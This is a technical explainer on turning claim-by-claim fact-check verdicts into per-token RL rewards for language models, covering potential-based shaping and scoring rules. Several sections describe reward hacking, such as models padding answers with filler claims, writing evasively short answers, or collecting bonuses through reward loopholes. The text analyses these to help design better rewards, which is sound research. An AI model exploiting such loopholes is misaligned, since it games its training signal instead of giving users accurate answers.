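# Per-token rewards from claim checks: when they keep the intended objective and when they distort it

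## How claim checks become rewards for single tokens

Per-token rewards from claim checks are a way to train large language models to make fewer factual errors. A checking program splits a model's answer into separate factual claims, compares each claim with a source, and rewards or penalizes the words that stated it based on the result. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the rewarded words more likely in similar contexts and the penalized words less likely. The method combines the automatic fact-checking of long texts, which researchers built to measure models, with the reinforcement learning that developers already use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

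### Policies, rewards and advantages

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this for choosing the next step is called a policy, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. Its policy switches the heater on or off according to the room's temperature, and it earns a reward whenever the room is close to the target.

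In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and that model's score serves as the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer or running the code. Neither approach suits long factual answers well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no fixed rule can establish whether a page of prose is accurate, and that a language model judging the whole page at once is prone to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods confidently. To work around these problems, developers check the claims one at a time.

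A reward is sparse if it comes once for a whole response, and dense if rewards arrive at many points within it. The sum of all rewards in one finished response is the response total. The sum from a given token to the end is that token's return-to-go. Training converts these sums into an advantage for each token, written A_t for the token at position t, and changes the model's parameters in proportion to

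A_t × ∇ log π(token t | text before it)

Here π is the policy. The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The update follows that direction if the advantage is positive and the opposite direction if it is negative. The advantage estimates how much higher the reward after the token was than expected before it. Subtracting that expectation, called the baseline, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

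Most RLHF set-ups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Lambert notes that many developers now switch it off when training reasoning models.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value model alongside the policy, typically a network of about the same size, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is its return-to-go minus that prediction. A designer can therefore put a reward at any token, and it will count toward the returns of that token and the ones before it, but not those after it. PPO also limits the size of each step. It compares a token's new probability with its probability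 under the policy that wrote the response, and once the ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the KL penalty to this limit, since both keep the policy near a known distribution.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model used in PPO. This saves memory and avoids a source of error, since a value model is hard to train to predict accurately at every token when only the last token carries a reward. In GRPO's usual form, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives that advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also gives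 a version for denser rewards, assigned at the end of each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward.

### The origin of claim-level checking

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the accuracy of model-written biographies by breaking each one into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences were too large to judge true or false, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A response's precision is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's was 58%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version from a retrieval system and a language model, with an error rate below 2%.

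Their score weights every fact equally and does not penalize omissions. A model can therefore score higher by writing fewer facts or by often declining to answer, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. This limitation is tolerable in evaluation, where the model cannot adapt to the score, but much more serious when the score is used as a reward.

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but other answers mix facts with advice, opinion and metaphor, so *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. It uses the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with names, then searches Google for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. In a human study of 320 claims, annotators found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that the researchers merged them with the inconclusive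 claims as "unsupported". An unsupported verdict from such a checker therefore usually means that the search found no proof, rather than a refutation. VeriScore also measures recall, which lowers the score of answers with few supported claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

These checkers were hard to use in training because they were slow, and a model in training may write thousands of responses an hour. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, then used the faster checker to compute a GRPO reward for whole responses. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group,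 applied the same idea to financial answers, checking each unit of knowledge against the documents the model had retrieved.

### One financial answer, step by step

Suppose a user gives a model a company's annual report and asks how 2024 went. The model writes:

> Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024. Net profit was 80 million euros. The company employed 5,200 people at the end of the year. Overall, it was a difficult year.

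According to the annual report, revenue fell by 4.1%. The answer's profit and headcount figures are correct. The false claim is an example from *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method for errors of this kind. The rest of the answer and the annual report's figures are illustrative.

The first step is to extract the claims. Li and colleagues define a claim as a minimal span of text that makes a verifiable assertion and that a checker can assess independently. A language model reading the answer would list three claims: the revenue, the profit and the headcount. It would leave out the last sentence, which is an opinion. Extractors can divide the same text differently. One might split the first sentence into "revenue declined in 2024", which is true, and "the decline was 11.4%", which is false. The answer's precision would then be three quarters instead of two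 thirds, even though its text is the same.

The checker then looks for evidence. In this example the user has supplied the document, so the checker only has to find the passage about revenue. For a question without a document, it would search the web or an encyclopedia.

The checker then labels each claim supported, contradicted or not verifiable. The profit and headcount claims are supported and the revenue claim is contradicted. If the annual report had omitted the headcount, that claim would be not verifiable. Systems differ in how they treat such claims. Li and colleagues count them as hallucinations, because their task requires the model to stay within the document. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses five labels, including one for statements of uncertain truth and two for statements the model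 hedged.

A verdict applies to a claim, but training needs token positions, so the fourth step is to find the tokens responsible. The checker of Li and colleagues returns the shortest wrong piece of text, "11.4%", and a program finds that string in the answer and identifies the tokens that cover it. If the checker cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong. In *FARCA* (2026), GPT-4o returns the source tokens along with each atomic fact, and the procedure discards any fact whose source it cannot find. Wen and colleagues match each statement to its sentence by their longest common subsequence and put the reward on the statement's last token, which here would be the end of "2024". The procedure in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) needs no list of claims. It runs the finished response through the model twice, with and without the information that the reward's verifier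 uses, and scores each token by how much the model's predictions change.

In the simplest scheme, the designer then gives each token of "11.4%" a reward of −1 and every other token zero. Other schemes also give positive rewards to the tokens of supported claims.

Finally, the update uses the negative advantage to lower the probability of "11.4%" after "total revenue declined by" when the model is given this annual report. The penalty doesn't indicate the right figure, so the lost probability goes to all the alternatives, including "4.1%", other wrong percentages, and vaguer wordings such as "slightly". Which of these gains most in the long run depends on the rewards that later samples receive.

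### Why anyone wants dense rewards

Under ordinary GRPO with precision as the only reward, the same answer scores 2/3. Suppose four of the eight responses in its group make no mistakes and score 1, while the other four score 2/3. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the example answer has an advantage of −1. Every token in the answer receives that −1, including those in the correct figures "80 million euros" and "5,200". Training can also reinforce errors. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* shows a database query with one wrong column, where credit from the other rewards outweighs the penalty for the error, so training reinforces the entire query, including the wrong column.

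Li and colleagues measured how few tokens are hallucinated in a pilot using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on FinLLM-Eval, a benchmark of financial questions whose answers must rest on numerical evidence. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%. In a 500-token response, the average comes to about 14 tokens, and a response-level penalty would apply equally to the other 486. But 94.7% of the groups of eight responses contained at least one hallucinated response, and groups with five or more hallucinated responses accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations. An all-or-nothing reward works poorly for such groups. If all eight responses contain an error, they all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the checker has marked the wrong tokens in each response. These proportions come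 from one model on one benchmark dense with figures, and they will differ on other tasks.

The penalty on true tokens does less harm than one would expect from a single update. The correct profit figure also appears in error-free responses, where it gets a positive advantage, and over many samples the undeserved penalties and credits tend to cancel. Lambert derives the underlying result that the basic policy-gradient update, averaged over samples, points in the direction that raises the expected response total. PPO's step limit and GRPO's division by the standard deviation disturb this somewhat. The main drawback of a sparse reward is therefore noise, which a developer can offset with more samples. Dense rewards can also reduce the noise, but adding rewards inside the response changes how the response total is calculated, and the new total may rank responses differently.

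Under the scheme that gives −1 to false tokens and zero to all others, the highest possible total is zero. An answer with the correct revenue figure reaches it, but so does an empty answer or one that says only "Overall, it was a difficult year". Rewards for whole responses have caused similar problems in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained on factual precision alone, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Yin and colleagues discouraged overly concise replies by adding a second reward for keeping at least as many units of knowledge as the original model. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded detail, a model in an early experiment answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then reciting many correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls claims that are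 true but do not address the prompt "filler claims". Among the methods that produce long answers, roughly 40% of those answers contained such claims.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. In all of these cases, it can happen even if every verdict is correct, because the designer cares about something the verdicts do not cover. The intended objective is the score the designer would give a whole response if every fact about it were known. The best policy under a reward is the one with the highest expected total per response. Once claim verdicts have become token rewards, is the best policy under those rewards still the best under the intended objective?

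## When two rewards have the same best policy

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem with much simpler agents. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and then to reach a goal. An untrained rider almost never reaches a distant goal by accident, so they also rewarded the agent for driving towards it, but they subtracted nothing when it drove away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

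*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) considers a simple case in which an agent moves along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back therefore earns +1, and an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than one that finishes. Subtracting 3 for each step back solves the problem, because the pair of steps then gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

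Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. The repaired bonus is an example of potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward equals the change in some function of the agent's situation. The agent therefore loses by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward.

### The theorem and its proof for text

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which added rewards are harmless. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

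F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training on text usually applies no discount (γ = 1). According to the theorem, a policy is optimal with F added if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds whether or not the potential is a good guide to the task. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

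The general proof covers environments with chance events and loops. Text has neither, which makes the proof short. The state s₀ is the prompt, and s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response. Choosing a token leads to exactly one new state, the old text with that token at the end. For a response of T tokens and no discount, the added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

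Summed over a response, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) depends only on the prompt. If Φ(s_T) has the same value c for every finished response, shaping adds the same constant, c − Φ(s₀), to the total reward of every response to the same prompt, so it doesn't change which response has the highest total.

The constant shifts the expected total of every policy equally, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) also point out. This matters in practice because a real model has limited knowledge and never reaches the theoretical optimum, so developers have to choose between imperfect policies.

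### What must happen at the last token

The condition on Φ(s_T) is easy to overlook, but without it every dense reward for text would satisfy the theorem. Each state contains the entire response so far, so Φ can be defined as the running total of the rewards that response has earned. The change in Φ at each token is then the reward at that token, so any dense reward, including the bicycle's bonus, can be written as a potential difference. Whether the reward is safe depends on whether its potential ends at the same value for every response.

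With a discount below 1, giving every response the same final potential c is not enough to keep the best policy unchanged. The discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so the final potential contributes γ^T c, which depends on the length of the response. A positive c would favour short answers and a negative c long ones. Setting the final potential to zero removes this length effect. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in their version for text and add that the shaping term and the base return must use the same discount factor. If a designer uses γ = 0.99 in the shaping formula but adds up the rewards without a discount, each token loses 1% of its potential. With an average potential of 0.5, a 500-token answer loses about 2.5 points just because of its length.

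When a response hits the token limit, the cut-off text should be treated as a finished response and its potential reset like any other. Otherwise the model can keep an accumulated bonus by running into the limit. Reinforcement learning usually cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, and Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that this introduces a bias under potential-based shaping.

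### The equal-sum test

When rewards are undiscounted, we can test whether an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged without finding a potential. Let B(y) be the sum of the extra rewards over a finished response y. The best policy stays the same for every base objective exactly when B(y) is the same for all finished responses to a given prompt. B(y) may differ between prompts, since the model does not choose its prompt.

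The constant-shift argument above proves one direction. For the other, suppose two responses y and z have B(y) > B(z). A base objective could score z above y by less than B(y) − B(z), and score all other responses far lower. The best response would then be z under the base objective, but y once the extra reward is added. So whenever the sums differ between responses, the extra reward changes the best response for some base objective.

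"Every base objective" is a strong requirement, since a designer has only one objective to protect. Suppose an error-free answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. A total bonus between 0 and 0.9 cannot make an answer with errors outscore an error-free one, but it still determines the ranking among answers that tie at 1. If it rewards each claim, it favours the answer with the most claims, including filler. A designer whose bonus passes the equal-sum test does not need to work out such cases one by one.

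Moving a reward to an earlier token in the same response also passes the test, because the sum of the response's rewards does not change. ABC and RED, two methods that divide one response-level score among its tokens, rely on this.

### A bonus for each true claim

For example, a designer might start with an intended score of 1 if every claim in the response is true and 0 otherwise. To make the reward dense, the designer adds 0.5 at the end of each true claim and subtracts 0.5 at the end of each false one. Response A makes two claims, both true. Response B makes seven, six true and one false.

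| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended score | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of claim bonuses | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Total with bonuses | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Correction at the last token | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Total after correction | 1 | 0 |

B has a higher uncorrected total than A, although A is the only response the designer wanted. Subtracting the accumulated bonus at the last token restores the original scores. In the theorem's terms, Φ is half the number of true claims so far minus half the number of false ones, and the correction is the final change in Φ, which returns it to zero.

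A response with seven true claims would total 4.5 and beat both, so a model that knew every fact would still give an error-free answer, only a long one. The bonus does harm when the model is unsure of its facts. Suppose the model has written two claims that are certainly true and is considering a third that is true with probability p. Adding the claim lowers the expected intended score by 1 − p and raises the expected bonus by p − 0.5, for a net effect of 2p − 1.5. The model therefore gains by adding any claim it is more than 75% sure of, whereas under the intended score alone it should add no claim it could be wrong about. Once an answer contains an error, further errors can't lower the intended score, so the threshold drops to 50%.

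A model writing text cannot return to an earlier state as the bicycle did, because every token makes the response longer. It can still collect extra reward by adding new claims. Each claim earns a bonus, and only the final correction subtracts it.

### With a KL penalty, the size of the total matters too

So far the best policy has simply been the one with the highest expected total. A KL penalty changes this. For one prompt, the training objective becomes the expected response total R(y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Define a distribution over whole responses by

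q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q itself. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive the same exponential form for the choice of a single token when the objective includes a bonus for randomness.

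An extra reward with sum B(y) multiplies the weight of each response by exp(B(y)/β). If B(y) is the same for all responses to the prompt, the factor cancels in Z and the optimum doesn't change. If B(y) varies among responses that the reference model can produce, the optimum changes, even if the ranking of responses stays the same. Equal sums are therefore necessary to preserve the optimum of the particular objective being used, not just of some possible objective.

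Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference model writes A and B equally often. Under the intended score, the best policy writes A about 7.4 times as often as B. With the uncorrected bonus, it writes B about 2.7 times as often as A. Reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.1 per claim gives A the higher total again, 1.2 against 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would then choose A over B, as intended. With the penalty, it writes A about 4.1 times as often as B instead of 7.4 times. The final correction restores the ratio to 7.4.

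With a KL penalty, scaling the rewards also changes the best policy. Doubling every total has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, and it raises the ratio of A to B from 7.4 to about 55. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has roughly this effect on each prompt. When a group's scores are close together, the division enlarges their differences, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

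### Safe shaping does not change the expected update

People add dense rewards to identify which tokens were at fault, but the theorem implies that a reward that passes the equal-sum test cannot add that information to the average update.

Let G_t be the return-to-go from position t under the base reward. With shaping and a final potential of zero, it becomes G_t − Φ(s_t), by the same cancellation as before. The state s_t is the text before the token, so the model has no influence on Φ(s_t) when it chooses the token. Averaged over the tokens that the policy might choose, the contribution of the potential to the update is

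−Φ(s_t) · Σ π(token | s_t) ∇ log π(token | s_t) = −Φ(s_t) · ∇ Σ π(token | s_t) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Li, Vu and colleagues use this argument to show that the expected gradient is the same with and without shaping.

Suppose B begins with the same two true claims as A, which bring the potential to 1.0. If the response stops there, its remaining rewards are the score of 1 and the correction of −1.0, which sum to 0. If it continues as B does, it receives another 2.0 for true claims, −0.5 for the false one, a score of 0 and a correction of −2.5, which sum to −1.0. Stopping is better by 1 point, the same as under the intended score. The false claim's immediate penalty of 0.5 doesn't change this difference because the claim also makes the final correction smaller by 0.5.

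When GRPO uses one advantage per response, safe shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every response in the group. Subtracting the group's average removes that constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages in every sample are the same as they would be without shaping.

Shaping can change the noise in the gradient estimates, because the potential enters the return-to-go just as a baseline does. *Beyond Imitation* comes close to testing this directly. Li, Vu and colleagues gave each token a reward based on how much a model's probability for it had risen during the second half of fine-tuning on example answers. The sparse version of their training gave the whole sum at the last token, and the dense version gave each token its own part. The totals are identical, and the two returns-to-go differ only by the reward the response has already received. On the AlpacaEval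 set of instructions, with GPT-4o as judge, the dense version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the fine-tuned starting model 60.6% of the time, and the sparse version beat it 57.9% of the time. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 61.0% and 46.6%. The results differed even though the expected gradients were equal, but noise may not be the only cause, because their software also clips updates.

The most useful potential is an estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose a model plans three claims, each true with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and receives 1 if all three are true and 0 otherwise. The chance of success is 0.729 before the first claim. It rises to 0.81 after one true claim, 0.9 after two and 1 after three, and drops to 0 at the first false one. With this chance as the potential, a response whose second claim is false receives +0.081 for the first claim, −0.81 for the second and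 nothing for the third. Each claim appears to be scored separately, but the best policy stays the same because the rewards sum to the intended score minus the potential of the prompt. That sum is 0 − 0.729 = −0.729 for this response and 1 − 0.729 = 0.271 for a fully correct one.

Counting claims makes a poor potential by comparison. When B has written its six true claims and is about to write the seventh, the return-to-go with shaping will be −2 or −3, depending on whether the seventh is true, compared with 1 or 0 without shaping. The gap between the two outcomes is the same, but the larger numbers make the updates noisier unless something subtracts the offset. Klassen suggests using an approximation of the optimal value function as the potential instead. That function gives the expected reward from each state onward under the best policy. For a grid world where each attempted move succeeds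 80% of the time, his slides set the potential to minus the estimated number of steps remaining, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

### Where a learned value estimate comes in

PPO's value model offers a second way for shaping to help. PPO builds its advantages from one-step errors, each equal to the reward plus the predicted value of the next state minus the predicted value of the current one. With no discount and a potential added, the error is

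r_t + [V(s_{t+1}) + Φ(s_{t+1})] − [V(s_t) + Φ(s_t)]

Adding shaping thus has the same effect as adding Φ to the value model's prediction. Wiewiora proves the corresponding result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for algorithms that learn Q-values, estimates of the future reward after each possible action. An agent whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. Müller and Kudenko accordingly find that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can increase this benefit.

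PPO normally relies on the value model's predictions instead of waiting for the full return. While those predictions are poor, the average update favors tokens that raise the potential, until the value model learns to cancel this effect. The unchanged-gradient result therefore holds only for full returns-to-go. The temporary effect can speed up learning. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to judge whether an agent's actions matched a written instruction, and used its judgment as a potential for PPO. They tested it on 15 tasks in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the only other reward came from reaching the goal. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had an average of 1,529 successful episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it.

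A poor potential can slow learning just as much, and the theorem sets no limit on the delay. It describes the best policy, so it is little help in predicting where a training run of fixed length will end. In *Beyond Imitation*, leaving a noisy value term in the reward instead of letting shaping remove it typically lowered the win rate by 2 to 7 percentage points, although in theory the term does not change the best policy.

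The theorem also does not show that the base objective is a good one. If the base reward is precision alone, shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged also keeps the incentive to write short, safe answers.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but one learned by a neural network may change during training. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem for their model, which predicts at every token how much of a response remains. The prediction lies between −1 and 0 and approaches 0 near the end, so it could serve as a potential that rewards progress towards finishing. Unlike an ordinary length penalty, it would not make short answers better overall. The researchers warn that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated together with the policy, so they recommend training the predictor first and then freezing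 it. They have not yet used the predictor in reinforcement learning.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, had already extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. Their version records the time at which the agent enters each state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The value added on entering a state is the same value subtracted on leaving it, even if the function has changed in between, so these terms still cancel in the sum.

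The two positions are compatible, and for language models the difference is mostly about keeping track of which version of the potential produced each reward. Training software usually scores responses only after generating them in full. If it uses one snapshot of the potential for the whole batch, with a final value of zero, then all responses to the same prompt receive the same constant offset. The offset may change between batches, but the expected gradient within each batch is still correct. Problems can arise when training mixes rewards from different snapshots, for example if two versions of the network score one response's tokens, or if a value model trains on old returns that contain an outdated offset. Freezing the potential, as Zhang and colleagues advise, prevents both problems.

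Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make a related mistake in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. A language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one, and they use this score as the potential. They claim that this leaves the best policy unchanged, however wrong the scores are. But their formula, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old subgoal g for both states. When the subgoal changes to g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of the Φ(s′, g) that the previous step added. If the finished subgoal scored 1 and the new one scores 0, the agent keeps a bonus for the switch. An agent that can cause extra switches could collect this bonus repeatedly. Using g′ in the first term would fix the formula. Their numerical check had only three states and no subgoals, and they turned shaping off in their larger experiment because the scoring was too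 slow, so neither could reveal the problem. A claim checker that rates progress on the current claim and starts again at each new one would have the same flaw.

### Guarantee, ideal or contrast

Li, Vu and colleagues use the theorem to guarantee that their per-token reward has the same best policies as an underlying task reward. Their reward is the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives to each token, which they show equals the task reward plus the change in a value function. However, the fine-tuned model already maximizes this task reward when the objective also includes a bonus for randomness, so the theorem is no reason to expect an improvement over that model.

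The researchers also train on a different reward. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their sum favours short answers. To offset this, the researchers subtract the log-probabilities of a half-trained checkpoint. The theorem does not cover that subtraction, so they instead prove that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in measured reward minus 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum length. If H is 1,000 tokens and the largest error is 0.01, the deduction is 20 points, so a measured gain of less than 20 does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

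Kim and Yun (2026) use the theorem as an ideal for comparison in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Lean is a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. Every step in a valid proof earns 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error earn −0.05 and the rest earn −0.1. Kim and Yun compare these rewards with an ideal potential, the probability that the proof so far can still be completed, which rises with each sound step and falls to zero at the first error. They state that the comparison motivates their design but does not prove that it preserves the best policy.

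That caution is justified. They also construct a potential for each proof by working backwards from zero at the end, but this works for any rewards because it considers one proof at a time. A real potential must assign a single number to the bare theorem statement, whereas this construction assigns it −5 if the model writes a valid five-step proof and −10 if it writes a valid ten-step proof of the same theorem. As ordinary rewards, the step scores would fail the equal-sum test and favour long proofs. Kim and Yun instead add each score, minus a baseline, directly to the advantage of the step's first token, without summing the scores over the response. On MiniF2F, with 64 attempts per problem, their method solved 59.2% of problems, compared with 57.9% for GRPO with only a final verdict and 57.5% for a version that summed the step rewards into returns.

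Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the theorem only as a point of contrast in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model write bonus rewards for grid puzzles and revise them after short trial runs. They don't claim that these rewards preserve the best policy, and they note that even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which policy is best. A bonus for each supported claim is also a milestone reward, except that a response can collect it many times. In a puzzle that requires fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, the revised rewards raised the success rate from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. A reward that isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy can therefore still teach the intended task very well. Wang and colleagues could confirm this because they measured success separately from the reward, which is harder to do when the task is to write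 a good factual answer.

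## Combining claim verdicts into one score for the response

Potential-based shaping preserves the base objective, so moving reward between tokens cannot fix a badly chosen one. A claim checker returns a list of verdicts, such as eight supported claims and two contradicted ones, and the designer can combine them into one score in many ways. The best policy maximizes the expected score, so the choice of scoring rule determines how many claims that policy makes and how sure it must be of each.

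### Writing down the intended objective

The designer has to decide what a true claim is worth, what a false one costs, how to treat filler, and how to score a model that declines to answer. In a simple version, each true and relevant claim earns 1 point, each false claim costs λ points, and each filler claim costs a small amount f for taking up the reader's time:

U(y) = true relevant claims − λ × false claims − f × filler claims

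An answer with no claims scores 0. The model should therefore abstain when every claim it could make has a negative expected value.

Suppose the model is considering a relevant claim that is true with probability p. Adding it changes the expected score by p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If a false claim loses as many points as a true one gains, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. *Only Say What You Know* derives the same rule for a gain u₁ and a loss u₂, with a threshold of u₂/(u₁ + u₂). It also shows that if the model's estimate of p is off by at most ε, the model loses at most (u₁ + u₂)ε on each claim, since a small error can only change decisions near the threshold. With λ = 3 and an error of 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2 points.

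Most published rewards count every claim equally, but a wrong dosage does more harm than a wrong middle name, and the tenth detail in an answer usually helps less than the first. A designer could weight claims to reflect these differences.

### Five possible claims

Suppose a model is writing a short biography and could include any of five relevant claims. Given the model's information, the claims are independently true with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The checker judges every claim correctly, and the designer has chosen λ = 3. For any number of claims, the best selection is the most probable ones, so the only choice left is how many to include. The table shows the expected score for each number of claims under six scoring rules, then the highest-scoring number under each rule and the value of that answer to the designer.

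| Scoring rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best number | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if true, 0 if false | 0.95 | 1.85 | 2.65 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 5 | −0.4 |
| +1 if true, −1 if false | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 4 | 1.0 |
| +1 if true, −3 if false | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Precision | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.730 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Supported/(claims + 1) | 0.475 | 0.617 | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.608 | 3 | 1.6 |
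| All-or-nothing | 0.950 | 0.855 | 0.684 | 0.410 | 0.164 | 1 | 0.8 |

Counting only the supported claims leaves errors unpenalized, so even the claim that is probably false raises the score by 0.40. The resulting answer is worth −0.4 to the designer, which is worse than no answer.

Expected precision is the average of the claims' probabilities, so any claim less certain than that average lowers it. Training on precision should therefore favor one claim at 0.95 over fifty at 0.94. The all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other, so each new claim multiplies the expected score by its probability and can never raise it. This is the only rule in the table for which independence matters. With true-or-false verdicts, it is equivalent to taking the minimum over all claims, as the PURE method does over the steps of a mathematical solution. If an empty answer counts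 as correct, it scores 1 and beats the single claim at 0.95. That can happen under any rule that depends only on whether the checker found a contradiction, such as the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR).

Dividing the supported claims by the number of claims plus one gives the answer the designer wanted, but only because of the particular numbers. Let S be the expected number of supported claims and n the number of claims. A further claim raises the score when

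(S + p)/(n + 2) > S/(n + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(n + 1)

The threshold is therefore the current score, which depends on everything else in the answer. Suppose the model knows little about a person and can make only three claims, with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of being true. The scores for one, two and three claims are 0.30, 0.37 and 0.375, so the highest-scoring answer makes all three. That answer is worth −3 points to the designer, who would prefer that the model abstain. On a familiar topic, the rule is too strict. A model with thirty claims at 0.99 each has a score of 0.958, so adding a claim at 0.95 would lower its score, even though the claim is worth 0.8 points to the designer.

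The F1 score that VeriScore reports behaves similarly. It is the harmonic mean of precision and a recall measure, which is the number of supported claims S divided by a target K and capped at 1. Until S reaches K, the harmonic mean simplifies to 2S/(n + K). A new claim raises it when p exceeds half the current score, so the threshold never exceeds 50%. With K = 5, the best answer in the example contains all five claims. F1 may be a reasonable way to compare finished models, but as a reward it would suit only a designer who thinks a false claim does no more harm than a true one does good.

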